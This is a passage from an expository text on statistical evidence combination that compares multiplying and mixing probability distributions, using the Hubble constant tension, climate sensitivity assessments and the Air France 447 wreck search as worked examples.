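Hill and Miller give two examples from physics, one in which the measurements agree and one in which they clash. The first uses eleven measurements of the mass of the top quark, an elementary particle. The usual check for agreement is χ², which is calculated by dividing each measurement's distance from the weighted mean by that measurement's standard deviation, squaring the results and adding them. For N sound measurements, χ² should be about N − 1, which is 10 here. The actual value is about 8, so the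 measurements agree well. The product of the eleven distributions has a standard deviation of 1.6 GeV (a unit of mass in particle physics), compared with 2.5 GeV for the most precise measurement. The product may still be too narrow, because all eleven measurements came from two detectors and may share errors.

The second example is the spacing of atoms in silicon crystals, where one of four measurements lies 2.6 of its own standard deviations from the mean of the product. χ² is 8.7 against an expected 3, and a value at least this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time. The task force that recommends values for the physical constants judged the outlying result inconsistent with the others and adjusted the uncertainties. Hill and Miller (2009), in *An Optimal Method to Combine Results from Different Experiments*, object to such adjustments as ad hoc. They argue that results with different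 means are not necessarily inconsistent, because a normal distribution gives every interval some probability. This is true, but the same argument would apply to a disagreement of any size.

### Two values for the Hubble constant

The Hubble constant is the present expansion rate of the universe. Astronomers measure it in kilometres per second per megaparsec (a megaparsec is about 3.3 million light years). A value of 70 means that galaxies recede 70 km/s faster for each additional megaparsec of distance.

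One way to measure the Hubble constant is to build a distance ladder. Geometry gives the distances to nearby objects, which calibrate the brightness of certain stars, such as the pulsating stars called Cepheids. These stars calibrate supernovae in the same galaxies. Supernovae are bright enough to give distances to galaxies so remote that cosmic expansion dominates their motion. Casertano, Anand and colleagues (2025) combined many such ladders in *The Local Distance Network*. The group, which included competing teams, voted on which methods to trust before calculating anything and agreed to publish whatever value resulted. Its result is 73.50 ± 0.81 km/s/Mpc. Leaving out the Cepheids hardly changes the central value.

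This local value is itself a kind of product. The group averaged the measurements by precision while allowing for the calibrations that they share.

The other way starts from the cosmic microwave background, light left over from the hot early universe. Casertano and colleagues compare their result with a value of 67.24 ± 0.35, which combines data from the Planck satellite and telescopes at the South Pole and in the Atacama Desert. The two values differ by 6.26. The standard deviation of the difference is √(0.81² + 0.35²) = 0.88, so the values are 7.1 standard deviations apart. If both errors were normal and correctly stated, the probability of a gap this large would be about one in a trillion.

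Multiplying the two distributions gives 68.2 ± 0.3. Measured in each estimate's own standard deviations, this is 2.8 above the microwave background value and 6.5 below the local network value. The microwave background gets 84% of the weight because its stated error is smaller.

*The Hubble tension* (2026) notes that an earlier microwave background value of 70.5 ± 1.6 from WMAP, the satellite before Planck, and a ladder value of 73.8 ± 2.4 raised no suspicion. Multiplying their distributions gave 71.5 ± 1.3. The present microwave background value is more than three standard deviations below that, so if it is right, multiplying two measurements that seemed to agree gave a misleading answer.

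### One number only if the model holds

*Hubble tension* (2026) explains that cosmologists infer the present expansion rate indirectly from the microwave background, using the sound horizon, the distance that pressure waves travelled through the early universe, as a standard ruler. They calculate the ruler's length, compare it with the pattern in the microwave background, and then work forward to the expansion rate today. Each step relies on ΛCDM, the standard cosmological model, which has six adjustable parameters and includes cold dark matter and a constant dark energy.

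If ΛCDM is wrong, the value calculated from it may not be the present expansion rate. *Distance-Ladder Measurements of the Hubble Constant* (2026) states that if the analyses on both sides survive scrutiny, the failure must lie in ΛCDM's extrapolation from the early universe to today. *Comparing measures of the Hubble and BAO tensions in ΛCDM* (2025) concludes that the microwave background and the local value conflict only under a particular model.

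Under ΛCDM, the microwave background and local results are both evidence about the present expansion rate, and multiplying their distributions is right if the error estimates are sound. Under a different model, cosmologists would have to reanalyse the microwave background data and multiply the new result by the local one. If they have no specific alternative, they can treat the microwave background value as the true rate plus an unknown offset, as *Clarifying the Hubble constant tension with a Bayesian hierarchical model* (2017) does. With no limit on the offset, the microwave background provides no information about the present rate, and the combined estimate is just the local one, 73.50 ± 0.81.

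The local value could also be wrong. *Late Time Dynamical Dark Energy and the CMB-Distance Ladder Tension* (2026) notes that astronomers have no consensus on the distance ladder. But one suspected error, that light from neighbouring stars makes Cepheids look too bright, has become less likely. *Dissecting the Hubble tension* (2026) reports that sharper images from the Webb telescope rule it out as the cause of the gap. Some evidence from outside the distance ladder also supports a high value. *TDCOSMO 2026* (2026) combines delays in light bent by the gravity of galaxies with two other methods and finds a 2.7 standard deviation conflict with Planck.

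### Enlarging the stated errors

Physicists have a routine remedy for milder clashes. In the Particle Data Group's *Review of Particle Physics* (2024), the standard compilation of particle properties, the compilers begin with the weighted mean and its error. If χ² is larger than N − 1, they multiply the error by a scale factor:

S = √(χ² / (N − 1))

They reason that at least one laboratory has probably underestimated its error. They don't know which, so they assume that all the laboratories underestimated theirs by the same factor. Multiplying every error by this factor, S, brings χ² down to N − 1. The weights stay in the same proportion, so the mean does not change.

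*Averaging Results with Theoretical Uncertainties* (2008) gives S as √χ² for two measurements. For the Hubble constant, S is 7.1, so the combined value becomes 68.2 ± 2.3. The microwave background value is now less than half a standard deviation from the centre, and the local value is 2.3 standard deviations away. Accepting this result means believing that the errors are really about 2.5 for the microwave background and 5.7 for the local network.

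The new width represents the uncertainty better than 0.3 does, but the distribution still has its only peak at 68.2, which neither method supports. The Particle Data Group would probably not apply the factor here, because χ²/(N − 1) is 50. It applies the factor when this ratio is somewhat above one. When the ratio is very large, it may instead make an educated guess at the error or give no average at all. The group also acknowledges that no single procedure can handle both cases where a stray result is wrong and cases where the main body of results is wrong.

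### Allowing for faulty measurements

Press (1996), in *Understanding Data Better with Bayesian and Global Statistical Methods*, developed a different remedy with his colleague Chris Kochanek. They assume that each measurement has a probability p of being sound, meaning that its stated error is right. Otherwise it is faulty and provides almost no information. Let Gᵢ(x) be the normal distribution that laboratory i reported, and let Bᵢ(x) be a normal distribution with the same centre but a very large standard deviation. Press used 30 for the Hubble constant. For two measurements,

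posterior(x) ∝ prior(x) × [p G₁(x) + (1 − p) B₁(x)] × [p G₂(x) + (1 − p) B₂(x)]

This uses both rules. Each bracket is a mixture, because a measurement is either sound or faulty and cannot be both. The brackets multiply each other because the two measurements are separate pieces of evidence. (G and B have to be full densities that each total one. Press's formula for them shows only the exponential part.)

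Multiplying out the brackets gives four terms, one for each combination of sound and faulty measurements. The area under each term, divided by the total area, is the probability of that combination. The table gives these probabilities for the Hubble constant with a flat prior on x. In the third column, p is 0.75; in the last, it is unknown and has a uniform prior between zero and one.

| Sound measurements | Value implied | p = 0.75 | p unknown |
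|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 68.2 ± 0.3 | under 1 in a billion | under 1 in a billion |
| Microwave background only | 67.2 ± 0.35 | 45% | 29% |
| Local network only | 73.5 ± 0.8 | 45% | 29% |
| Neither | 70 ± 21 | 11% | 42% |

The posterior has two peaks, at 67.2 and 73.5, and for p = 0.75 its density between them falls to less than a hundredth of the height of either. The plain product is still the first term of the formula, but it has almost no weight because two sound measurements would hardly ever differ this much. For the compromise at 68.2 to have half the probability, the chance that any given measurement is faulty would have to be about one in five billion. When p is unknown, the clash is also evidence that faults are common, which explains the higher probability that neither measurement is sound.

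When measurements agree, the same formula gives nearly the plain product of their distributions. For the WMAP value and the distance-ladder value from the same period, with p = 0.75, the probability that both are sound is 88%.

The next table shows how much probability each method puts within two standard deviations of either measurement, and how much it puts in the gap between those ranges. The mixture has equal weights, and the last row uses p = 0.75.

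| Method | Near 67.2 | In the gap | Near 73.5 | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain product | 19% | 81% | 0% | 0% |
| Product with enlarged errors | 22% | 50% | 5% | 23% |
| Equal mixture | 48% | 2% | 48% | 2% |
| Sound or faulty | 43% | 3% | 43% | 11% |

Press's method gives a result close to the equal mixture here, although it starts by multiplying. Unlike a plain product, it also limits how far a laboratory can pull the result towards its own value by publishing an unrealistically small error. Once the measurements clearly clash, a smaller error makes that laboratory's peak narrower but does not raise its total probability.

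The result depends on how much one trusts each measurement. A measurement counts as faulty if its stated error is wrong for any reason, including, for the microwave background, a failure of ΛCDM. A cosmologist who gave the microwave background value a 60% chance of being sound and the local network value a 90% chance would put about 80% of the probability on the local peak. Kochanek's variant gives each measurement its own unknown probability of being sound. With uniform priors, this is equivalent to setting p = 0.5, which puts 37% of the probability on each peak and 26% on neither measurement being sound. The width chosen for faulty measurements matters little. Reducing it from 30 to 10 changes the percentages for p = 0.75 by a point or less.

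Press applied the method to 13 measurements made with various techniques. They overlapped enough to give a distribution with a single peak and a 95% range of 66 to 82, and the method gave most of them about a 75% probability of being sound. When he divided all the stated errors by three, the distribution split into three peaks. *Median Statistics, H_0, and the Accelerating Universe* takes the median of the same 13 values, ignoring their stated errors, and gets 73, close to Press's mean of 74.

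A combined distribution should allow for the possibility that neither side is right. According to *Distance-Ladder Measurements of the Hubble Constant*, one camp in the late twentieth century favoured a value near 50 and another a value near 100. The Hubble Space Telescope later gave a measurement of 72 ± 8. A distribution with peaks at 50 and 100 would have put most of its probability too far from that result, and one centred between the two values would have done better.

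Press warned that his method assumes independent measurements, so a group can "stuff the ballot box" by repeating the same mistake. The team behind a leading distance ladder published 73.04 ± 1.04 in 2022 and 73.49 ± 0.93 in 2025, after checking its Cepheids with the Webb telescope. If someone replaced the local network's value with these two results, treated them as separate measurements and kept p at 0.75, the probability of the microwave background peak would fall from 45% to less than 2%.

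## Lines of evidence on climate sensitivity

Climate sensitivity is the long-run rise in the Earth's average surface temperature after atmospheric carbon dioxide doubles. A 1979 report by Jule Charney and colleagues estimated it at between 1.5 and 4.5 kelvins (K), which are the same size as degrees Celsius, and in 2013 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) still gave that range. No one can measure the sensitivity directly, because carbon dioxide has not yet doubled and the climate has not settled. Researchers infer it from the physics of clouds and water vapour, from thermometer records since the nineteenth century, and from traces of ice ages and ancient warm periods.

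Estimating climate sensitivity is close to the situation Roodman had in mind, where several different methods bear on one number. A climate scientist can also calculate how probable the observed ice-age cooling would be if the sensitivity were 2, 3 or 6 K. These probabilities form a likelihood, which the biological anchors lacked, so Bayes' rule applies directly.

### Why early estimates had a fat tail

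Estimates published in the early 2000s often put the probability of a sensitivity above 6 K at more than 5%. In *Can we believe in high climate sensitivity?* (2006), Annan and Hargreaves attributed this to how researchers had used the evidence. A typical study combined one set of data, such as the cooling after a volcanic eruption, with a uniform prior that ended at some upper limit. Those data alone could not rule out high values. The next study used different data but started again from the uniform prior, so it could not rule them out either.

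The uniform prior was far from neutral. A uniform prior from 0 to 20 K puts 70% of its probability above 6 K before any data are considered. Even with an upper limit of 10 K, it makes a value outside Charney's range more than twice as likely as one inside it.

The prior's upper limit also affected the results. Data usually constrain the rate at which the Earth sheds extra heat as it warms, and the sensitivity is inversely proportional to that rate. A rate of zero would mean unlimited warming. If the errors in the rate are normally distributed, zero still has a positive likelihood, so the likelihood levels off at high sensitivities instead of falling to zero. With a uniform prior, the posterior's tail then ends only where the prior does. Annan and Hargreaves got very different 95% limits from the same satellite data when they ended the prior at 10, 20 and 50 K.

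A prior cannot be uniform in every variable at once. For example, if someone measures X as 2 ± 0.5, a uniform prior on X gives a 2.3% chance that X exceeds 3, while a uniform prior on X⁴ gives a 7.8% chance that X⁴ exceeds 81, which is the same event.

Their remedy was to multiply a prior from a survey of experts by a likelihood from satellite measurements of the Earth's heat balance, which gave a 5–95% range of 1.2–3.6 K. They then tried a prior with deliberately exaggerated tails, which put 15% of its probability above 6 K, and the range widened only to 1.3–4.2 K. This prior did not rule out high values, since combining it with invented data that pointed to about 9 K moved the range to 6.4–14.3 K. They also multiplied the satellite likelihood into two earlier estimates that already drew on several kinds of data, and in both cases the upper 95% limit was no more than 4 K.

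Multiplying the distributions assumes that the estimates are independent. Annan and Hargreaves thought the satellite analysis was independent because it compared radiation with surface temperature directly, without using a climate model or the long-term warming trend. The expert survey was also more than ten years older than the analysis. But Annan and Hargreaves acknowledged that results from different data might share errors, especially where researchers had interpreted all of them with complex climate models. They knew of no meaningful discussion of the problem.

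### The 2020 assessment

Sherwood, Webb and colleagues (2020), in *An assessment of Earth's climate sensitivity using multiple lines of evidence*, carried out this programme on a much larger scale. The 25 authors included Annan and Hargreaves. They first chose a single definition of climate sensitivity, because earlier studies had sometimes used the same name for slightly different quantities. They extrapolated their measure, S, from the first 150 years after a sudden quadrupling of carbon dioxide. In climate models, the equilibrium warming from one doubling is on average about 6% higher than S.

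The calculation rests on the equation

S = F / λ

F is the forcing, the extra heat that a doubling of carbon dioxide traps, which the authors put at 4.0 ± 0.3 watts per square metre. λ is the rate at which the planet sheds extra heat, in watts per square metre for each kelvin of warming. The authors write λ with a minus sign. Each line of evidence gives a likelihood for λ.

The process evidence concerns the feedbacks that make up λ. A warmer surface radiates more heat, which raises λ, while more water vapour and less ice lower it. Cloud feedbacks are the hardest to estimate. Six feedbacks were assessed from observations and detailed simulations, then added up. They are different quantities, so this step adds their means and variances instead of multiplying their distributions. The total for λ is 1.30 ± 0.44, which corresponds to a sensitivity of about 3.1 K.

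The historical evidence is the warming since the nineteenth century, about 1 K. It gives λ = (ΔF − ΔN)/ΔT, where ΔF is the change in forcing, ΔN is the heat still flowing into the oceans and ΔT is the warming. The main uncertainty in ΔF is how much warming aerosols (fine particles, largely from burning fuel) have offset. The estimate also includes a correction for a pattern effect. So far the oceans have warmed in a geographical pattern that seems to let the planet shed heat more easily than it will later, so the uncorrected record makes the climate look less sensitive than it is.

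The evidence from past climates comes mainly from two periods. At the height of the last ice age, about 20,000 years ago, the Earth was around 5 K colder, and ice sheets, dust and lower greenhouse gas levels had reduced the forcing by an estimated 8.4 watts per square metre. Dividing 8.4 by 5 gives a λ of about 1.7 and a sensitivity of about 2.4 K, before corrections. The other period, about three million years ago, was warm, and its most likely sensitivity is 3.2 K. The largest uncertainty for the ice age is the effect of the ice sheets. For the warm period, it is the carbon dioxide level, which for the ice age is known from air trapped in ice cores.

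To a good approximation, the combined result is

p(λ | all evidence) ∝ p(λ) × p(process | λ) × p(historical | λ) × p(past climates | λ)

The prior p(λ) is uniform and appears once, so there are no extra copies to divide out. The full calculation samples all the unknowns together, including the forcings and the corrections, and weights each sample by the product of its likelihoods.

The result for S has a median of 3.1 K, a 66% range of 2.6–3.9 K and a 90% range of 2.3–4.7 K. The table compares the 66% range with the range from each line of evidence alone. The process and historical rows are rough conversions of the paper's normal approximations for λ into sensitivities. The row for past climates gives the paper's "likely" range.

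| Evidence | Range for S | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Process | 2.3–4.6 K | 2.3 K |
| Historical | 2.5–7 K | 4.5 K |
| Past climates | 1.5–5 K | 3.5 K |
| All three | 2.6–3.9 K | 1.3 K |

Multiplication also shrinks the fat upper tail. In the same normal approximations, at λ = 0, where warming would have no limit, the historical likelihood is still 15% of its maximum and the process likelihood is 1.3% of its maximum. Their product is about 0.2% of its own maximum, so two weak pieces of evidence against extreme values combine into fairly strong evidence. Ice-age cooling reduces the tail further. The 90% range from process and historical evidence is 2.2–6.9 K, and adding past climates lowers the upper end to 4.7 K.

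Sherwood and colleagues also argue qualitatively that S could exceed 4.5 K only if three conditions, each of them possible, all held. The first is that clouds amplify warming more than observations and simulations suggest. The second is that either aerosols hid a great deal of past warming or the pattern effect is unusually large. The third is that either ice sheets and dust cooled the ice-age world much less than expected or feedbacks are much weaker in cold climates than in warm ones.

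### Testing the result

Because the answer depends on many judgements, the authors repeated the calculation under other assumptions.

| Calculation | 66% range | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Main calculation | 2.6–3.9 K | 2.3–4.7 K |
| Errors with fatter tails | 2.5–4.0 K | 2.2–4.9 K |
| Prior uniform in S | 2.8–4.5 K | 2.4–5.7 K |
| No process evidence | 2.4–4.1 K | 2.0–5.2 K |
| No process evidence, prior uniform in S | 2.8–5.2 K | 2.3–6.9 K |

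They also left out the historical record, the ice age and the warm period, one at a time. In all the tests they considered plausible, the 66% range stayed within 2.3–4.5 K and the 90% range within 2.0–5.7 K. They did not consider the tests in the last two rows of the table plausible, because both would require dismissing all the process evidence, and with it much of the physical understanding of the climate.

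The fatter tails allow for surprises within each line of evidence, much as Press's method allowed for faulty measurements. The fatter tails make little difference because the lines agree and a surprise in one does not affect the others.

The choice of prior matters more. Using a prior uniform in S instead of one uniform in the feedbacks raises the upper end of the 66% range by 0.6 K. Sherwood and colleagues preferred the prior uniform in the feedbacks, because a prior uniform in S assumes that the feedbacks offset one another before any evidence is considered. Learning about the ice feedback would then change one's beliefs about the cloud feedback, with no physical reason for the link. This is a good argument against the prior uniform in S, but it does not show that the prior uniform in the feedbacks is right.

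### Errors that the lines share

The assessment explains dependence with a thermometer whose errors have a standard deviation of 2 °C. Combining two independent readings of the same water, taken with different technologies, reduces the standard deviation to 1.4 °C. Reading the same thermometer twice leaves it at 2 °C if the error is the same each time. Combining readings from two thermometers made by one manufacturer gives a standard deviation between these values, depending on what causes their errors.

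The in-between cases follow a simple formula. Suppose two estimates have the same standard deviation σ and their errors have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is (σ² + σ² + 2ρσ²)/4, so

combined standard deviation = σ√((1 + ρ)/2)

| Correlation ρ | Combined standard deviation |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71σ |
| 0.5 | 0.87σ |
| 1 | σ |

If two estimates have a correlation of 0.5, adding the second reduces the standard deviation by less than half as much as it would if they were independent. For n estimates, each with standard deviation σ and with correlation ρ between every pair, the combined standard deviation is σ√((1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n), which never falls below σ√ρ. With a correlation of 0.5, even a thousand estimates are therefore no better than two independent ones.

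Sherwood and colleagues looked for errors that would affect more than one line of evidence and sorted them by whether they would push the estimates in the same direction or in opposite directions. For example, if clouds respond less to the geographical pattern of warming than models suggest, the historical record gives too high an estimate of sensitivity, but past climates may give one that is too low. Errors that push in opposite directions partly cancel, so they act as a negative correlation between the lines. The researchers ignored these errors because doing so can only overstate the uncertainty.

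They found one serious case of errors that reinforce each other. They treat the recent pattern of ocean warming as temporary, but if it is partly a lasting response to carbon dioxide, both the process and the historical evidence lead to overestimates of S. They modelled this as a shared error in λ with a standard deviation of 0.21, while the total errors for the two lines have standard deviations of 0.44 and 0.55. This implies a correlation of about 0.18 between the total errors, which raises the combined standard deviation of λ from 0.34 to 0.37. In their calculation, the 90% range for S from the two lines widened from 2.2–6.9 K to 2.1–7.4 K.

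They left out evidence when they could not judge how much it depended on the other evidence. They omitted a third ancient period, a burst of warming 56 million years ago, because they had no firm basis for treating it as more independent of the later warm period. They also left out "emergent constraints", which use relationships found across climate models to infer the sensitivity from present-day observations. Adding these would have raised both ends of the 66% range by 0.1 K.

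A mistake that nobody has thought of could still affect several lines of evidence. The authors reply that only clouds seem able to produce a very large unexpected feedback, and that this feedback should have shown up in the historical record or in past climates unless a second unexpected effect cancelled it. The tests that drop a whole line also help, since they remove any dependence between that line and the rest.

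### Different readings of the same evidence

In 2021, the IPCC narrowed its likely range from 1.5–4.5 K to 2.5–4.0 K. It drew on the same kinds of evidence but did not adopt the formal product. *Towards robust community assessments of the Earth's climate sensitivity* (Marvel and Webb, 2025) explains that the IPCC based its confidence on how far the individual lines of evidence supported the range. It had only medium confidence in the upper end, largely because the lines did not all support the same limit. In a product, by contrast, one strong line can exclude values that the others allow.

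A critic's reanalysis of the 2020 assessment found a much lower sensitivity, with a median of 2.2 K and a 66% range of 1.75–2.7 K. It kept the equations but replaced the chosen prior with one computed from the statistical model, so that the stated ranges would match long-run frequencies as closely as possible. It also estimated the likelihoods differently. With the original inputs, these changes raised the sensitivity slightly. The large difference came from new inputs, including a weaker cloud feedback and a 14% reduction in the forcing used to convert λ into S for the process and historical lines.

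This range and the original one overlap only between 2.6 and 2.7 K. Each is narrow because it depends on its own inputs being right. Multiplying the two results would be a mistake, since they use mostly the same observations and their errors are far from independent. They are competing interpretations of that evidence, and mixing them with equal weight gives a 66% range of about 2.0–3.5 K.

Marvel and Webb, who both helped write the 2020 assessment, show that accounting for the pattern effect in the historical record lowers the most likely λ from 1.53 to 1.0, which raises the corresponding sensitivity from about 2.6 K to 4 K. They acknowledge that the assessment took its pattern effect from the data set that gives the largest estimate, so the correction may be too large and its uncertainty understated. A smaller correction would lower the sensitivity.

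Other evidence would raise the sensitivity estimate. In a 2020 reconstruction by Tierney and colleagues, the ice age was 6.1 K colder than today, with a 95% range of only 5.7–6.5 K. In a simple model that uses only evidence from the ice age, the assessment's inputs give a 90% range of 1.2–3.7 K for the sensitivity, while Tierney's give 2.6–4.7 K. Marvel and Webb warn that the reconstruction may be too cold and its range too narrow, because it relies on a single climate model.

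They also describe what they call the Twin Peaks problem, in which two likelihoods that barely overlap can have a very narrow product. (The product of two normal likelihoods keeps the same width as they move apart, but these likelihoods are not normal.) Suppose one line of evidence shows that the sensitivity is above 3 K and another shows that it is below 4 K, which leaves a range of 1 K. If the upper limit were 3.2 K instead, the range would be only 0.2 K, even though the two lines would be closer to contradicting each other. Sherwood and colleagues use the first pair of limits to show that lines of evidence can look different without being inconsistent. Marvel and Webb ask whether lines with so little overlap are measuring the same thing.

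The lines of evidence on climate sensitivity may not all bear on the same quantity, because feedbacks in an ice age could differ from feedbacks in a warmer world. Marvel and Webb compare a model in which the feedback parameter λ is the same in all climates with one in which it changes with temperature. The second model makes the ice-age and historical evidence more compatible. With the assessment's inputs, the evidence is 1.33 times as probable under the second model as under the first; with Tierney's inputs, the ratio is 0.93. If the two models start out equally probable, the second ends up with a probability of 57% using the assessment's inputs or 48% using Tierney's, so the evidence hardly distinguishes between them.

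Marvel and Webb propose using both rules in future assessments. If researchers cannot agree on one model, they should multiply the evidence within each model and then mix the results by Bayesian model averaging. Marvel and Webb would also mix the priors of different experts, starting with equal weights. An expert whose prior was very narrow and centered far from the values the evidence supports would then lose weight, because the evidence was improbable under that prior.

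The same choice arises when researchers combine published estimates of a single input. Marvel and Webb pooled estimates of ice-age cooling from reconstructions and climate models. Treating them as measurements of one value, which amounts to multiplying normal distributions, gives a 90% range of 4.5–4.8 K. Allowing the studies to differ for reasons beyond their stated errors gives 4.8–5.9 K. The first range is less than a third as wide as the second, and the two barely overlap.

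### Averaging rival climate models

Climate models are computer simulations of the atmosphere, oceans and land. Each has its own sensitivity, ranging from 1.8 to 5.6 K in the latest generation. Sherwood and colleagues used climate models to interpret observations but did not treat the spread of the models' sensitivities as evidence.

Jiang, Shi and Raftery (2026), in *Estimating Climate Sensitivity Using Bayesian Model Averaging for CMIP Models*, mix the models instead. They estimate a different quantity, the warming for each trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide that people emit, which is more directly useful for setting emission limits. For each of 37 models, they fit a straight line to the simulated temperatures as cumulative emissions rise. The slope is that model's answer. They then compare the line with the observed temperatures of 2016 to 2024 and give model k a weight proportional to

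(σₖ²)^(−n/2)

where σₖ² is the average squared error, after allowing for the way one year's error carries over into the next, and n = 9 is the number of years. Within each model, then, the errors of the nine years multiply, because the years are separate pieces of evidence about how well that model fits. Across the models, the distributions are averaged with these weights.

Mixing suits this problem because the models are competing descriptions of one planet. A model that warms by 0.4 K per trillion tonnes and one that warms by 0.8 K cannot both be correct, and multiplying their distributions would favour a value near 0.6 K that neither predicts. Because a simulation does not measure the Earth, running it again gives a more certain estimate of that model's warming per trillion tonnes but does not show whether the model is right. Multiplying equally wide distributions from 37 models would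 give a result about six times narrower than any one of them, without using any observed temperatures.

Jiang and colleagues mention a 2024 analysis by Li and Cummins, who fitted a common sensitivity to 31 climate models and obtained a 95% range of 3.18–3.44 K. That may be a good estimate of what the models have in common, but individual models differ by several kelvins, so the range seems too narrow to describe the uncertainty about the Earth's sensitivity.

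The mixture gives 0.58 K per trillion tonnes, with a 90% range of 0.37–0.79 K. No model gets more than 11% of the weight, and seven get almost none. The IPCC's estimate has a mean of 0.45 K and a standard deviation of 0.18 K. Jiang and colleagues describe the IPCC's 0.27–0.63 K as a 90% range, but it extends only one standard deviation on either side of the mean. If the distribution were normal, the 90% range would be about 0.15–0.75 K, so they narrowed the range by more than their comparison suggests.

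The weights are the method's weak point because they rest on nine years of temperatures, which natural variability can easily push up or down, and they react strongly to small differences in fit. A model whose average squared error is 50% larger than another's gets about a sixth as much weight. Many of the models are also closely related. Jiang and colleagues grouped 51 simulations into 37 families so that a model with several runs would not count several times, but some families still share much of their design. If none of the models is right, the weights can only rank them against one another. Jiang and colleagues tested the method by fitting it to data up to 2018, 2019, 2020 and 2021 and comparing its forecasts with temperatures up to 2024. The forecasts followed the observations well, although a few years of warming are a limited test of projections to 2100.

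## The search for Air France Flight 447

In 2011, analysts both multiplied and mixed probability distributions to map the probable location of the wreck of Air France Flight 447. They later concluded that they should have multiplied by one distribution that they had mixed in. Unlike the value of climate sensitivity, the location of the wreck is now known, because searchers found it.

### Two years of failed searches

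The Airbus A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on 31 May 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice in the probes that measure airspeed caused false readings, and the aircraft stalled and fell into the Atlantic early the next morning, according to *Accident to the Airbus A330 registered F-GZCP operated by Air France* by the French air accident investigation bureau (BEA). The aircraft had been transmitting its position every ten minutes. BEA used the last known position and the time when all messages stopped to calculate that the wreck lay within 40 nautical miles (74 km) of that position, in a circle of more than 17,000 km².

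Ships recovered the first debris only on 6 June, 38 nautical miles north of the last known position. Three underwater searches then failed, as BEA's *Sea Search Operations* (2012) describes. In June and July 2009, ships towed hydrophones near the seabed to listen for the locator beacons on the two flight recorders, but heard nothing. A sonar search in August scanned about 1,230 km² that the hydrophones had not covered. In April and May 2010, sonar covered another 6,300 km², beginning with a rectangle that a group of oceanographers had recommended.

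The oceanographers had used several models of the currents to trace bodies and debris back to the time of the crash. They discarded outlying results, assumed that the error in each remaining estimate was normally distributed, and took a weighted mean, which is much like multiplying normal distributions. They were 95% confident that the wreck lay in the resulting rectangle of about 3,000 km². But in their own review of the failure, *Search of the AF447 wreckage area*, Ollitrault, Bentamy and colleagues identify a weakness that the estimates shared. Every model had poor information about the currents near the last known position, because the nearest drifting buoys were at least 100 km away on the first two days after the crash.

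In July 2010, BEA asked Metron, an American consulting firm, to produce a probability map that took account of everything known about the crash and the failed searches. BEA published the map in January 2011, and a new search began on 25 March. On 3 April, an underwater vehicle photographed the wreck at a depth of 3,900 metres, 6.5 nautical miles from the last known position.

### Mixing three scenarios

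Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014), in *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, explain how they made the map. Some of the information about the crash was contradictory, so they organised it into scenarios, each consistent in itself. They gave each scenario a distribution for the wreck's location and a subjective weight, then mixed them:

prior = 0.35 × uniform + 0.35 × earlier accidents + 0.30 × drift

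The uniform distribution has the same density throughout the 40-mile circle. The accident distribution is based on nine earlier flights that lost control at cruising altitude, which all crashed within 20 nautical miles of where the emergency began. Stone and colleagues represented this data with a normal distribution centred on the last known position, with a standard deviation of 8 nautical miles in each direction. The table shows the probability each distribution assigns to different distances.

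| Nautical miles from last known position | Uniform | Earlier accidents | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 6% | 54% | 30% |
| 10 to 20 | 19% | 41% | 30% |
| 20 to 40 | 75% | 4% | 40% |

Mixing suits the accident and uniform distributions because the flight either ended much as the nine others did or ended in some other way. Multiplying them would have left the accident distribution unchanged, since the uniform one is flat, and the map would not have allowed for an unusual crash. The team did use multiplication to apply the 40-mile limit, because cutting a distribution off at the circle and rescaling it is the same as multiplying it by one inside the circle and by zero outside, then rescaling.

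For the drift distribution, the team started from the places where ships had recovered bodies between 6 and 10 June. A program moved simulated bodies backward in time in one-hour steps, reversing the effects of wind and current and adding random variation to both. The resulting positions spread far beyond the 40-mile circle. Because the currents were so uncertain, the team gave this distribution a slightly lower weight than the others.

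### Multiplying by the chance of a miss

The team represented the prior by 75,000 simulated wreck positions with equal weights. Let wₙ be the weight of position n, and let dₙ be the probability that a particular search would have found the wreck if it lay there. When the search fails, Bayes' rule gives

new wₙ ∝ wₙ × (1 − dₙ)

The likelihood is the chance that a search misses the wreck. For the sonar searches, the team put this at 10% if the wreck was inside the searched area and 100% if it was outside. If sonar covers an area that holds 30% of the probability and finds nothing, the area's share falls to 0.03/(0.03 + 0.70), or about 4%, and every point elsewhere becomes 37% more probable. The team updated on the failed searches in order, using the posterior from each as the prior for the next.

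Multiplying the chances of several misses assumes that they are conditionally independent. For the aircraft that looked for floating debris during the first six days, the team estimated the chance of a miss on each leg of each flight and multiplied these to get an overall chance, q(n), for each position. The results implied that the aircraft should probably have found something. The team suspected that the search had been ineffective for some reason they did not know, which would have affected many legs at once. They gave this a probability of 0.7 and used

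chance of a miss = 0.7 + 0.3 × q(n)

This is a mixture inside a likelihood, like the one Press used for the Hubble constant, where each measurement could be sound or faulty. If ten legs pass over a spot and each has a 70% chance of missing the debris, the chance that all ten miss it is less than 3% if the legs are independent, which is q(n), but 71% under the mixture. An area therefore kept at least 70% of its weight relative to an unsearched one, however often the aircraft flew over it.

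The team also mixed two assumptions about the beacons. They gave each beacon an 80% chance of surviving the crash and the hydrophones a 90% chance of detecting a working beacon within 1,730 metres. If the beacons survive or fail independently, the chance of detecting at least one is

0.8² × (1 − 0.1²) + 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.92

For the case where the beacons were mounted so close together that they would survive or fail as a pair, the team counted them as one, which gives a detection probability of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. They gave this case a weight of 0.75 and the case of independent beacons a weight of 0.25, for an overall detection probability of 0.77. When searchers passed within range of a position and heard nothing, the team therefore multiplied that position's weight by 0.23.

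### The drift result as evidence

Stone and colleagues write that they should have treated the drift distribution as a likelihood. The prior would then have been an equal mixture of the uniform and accident distributions, multiplied by the drift distribution and rescaled.

The reason is that the places where the ships found the bodies are evidence about the wreck's location, not a rival account of the crash. Bodies would have drifted on the currents whether the aircraft lost control or flew on for several minutes. There is also no shared prior to remove, because the backward calculation started from the bodies and used nothing about the flight except the 40-mile limit.

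Suppose the circle contains just three cells. The table gives the probability that the wreck is in each.

| Distribution | Cell A | Cell B | Cell C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform and accidents, equally mixed | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Drift | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| Mixed with weights 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Multiplied | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.40 |

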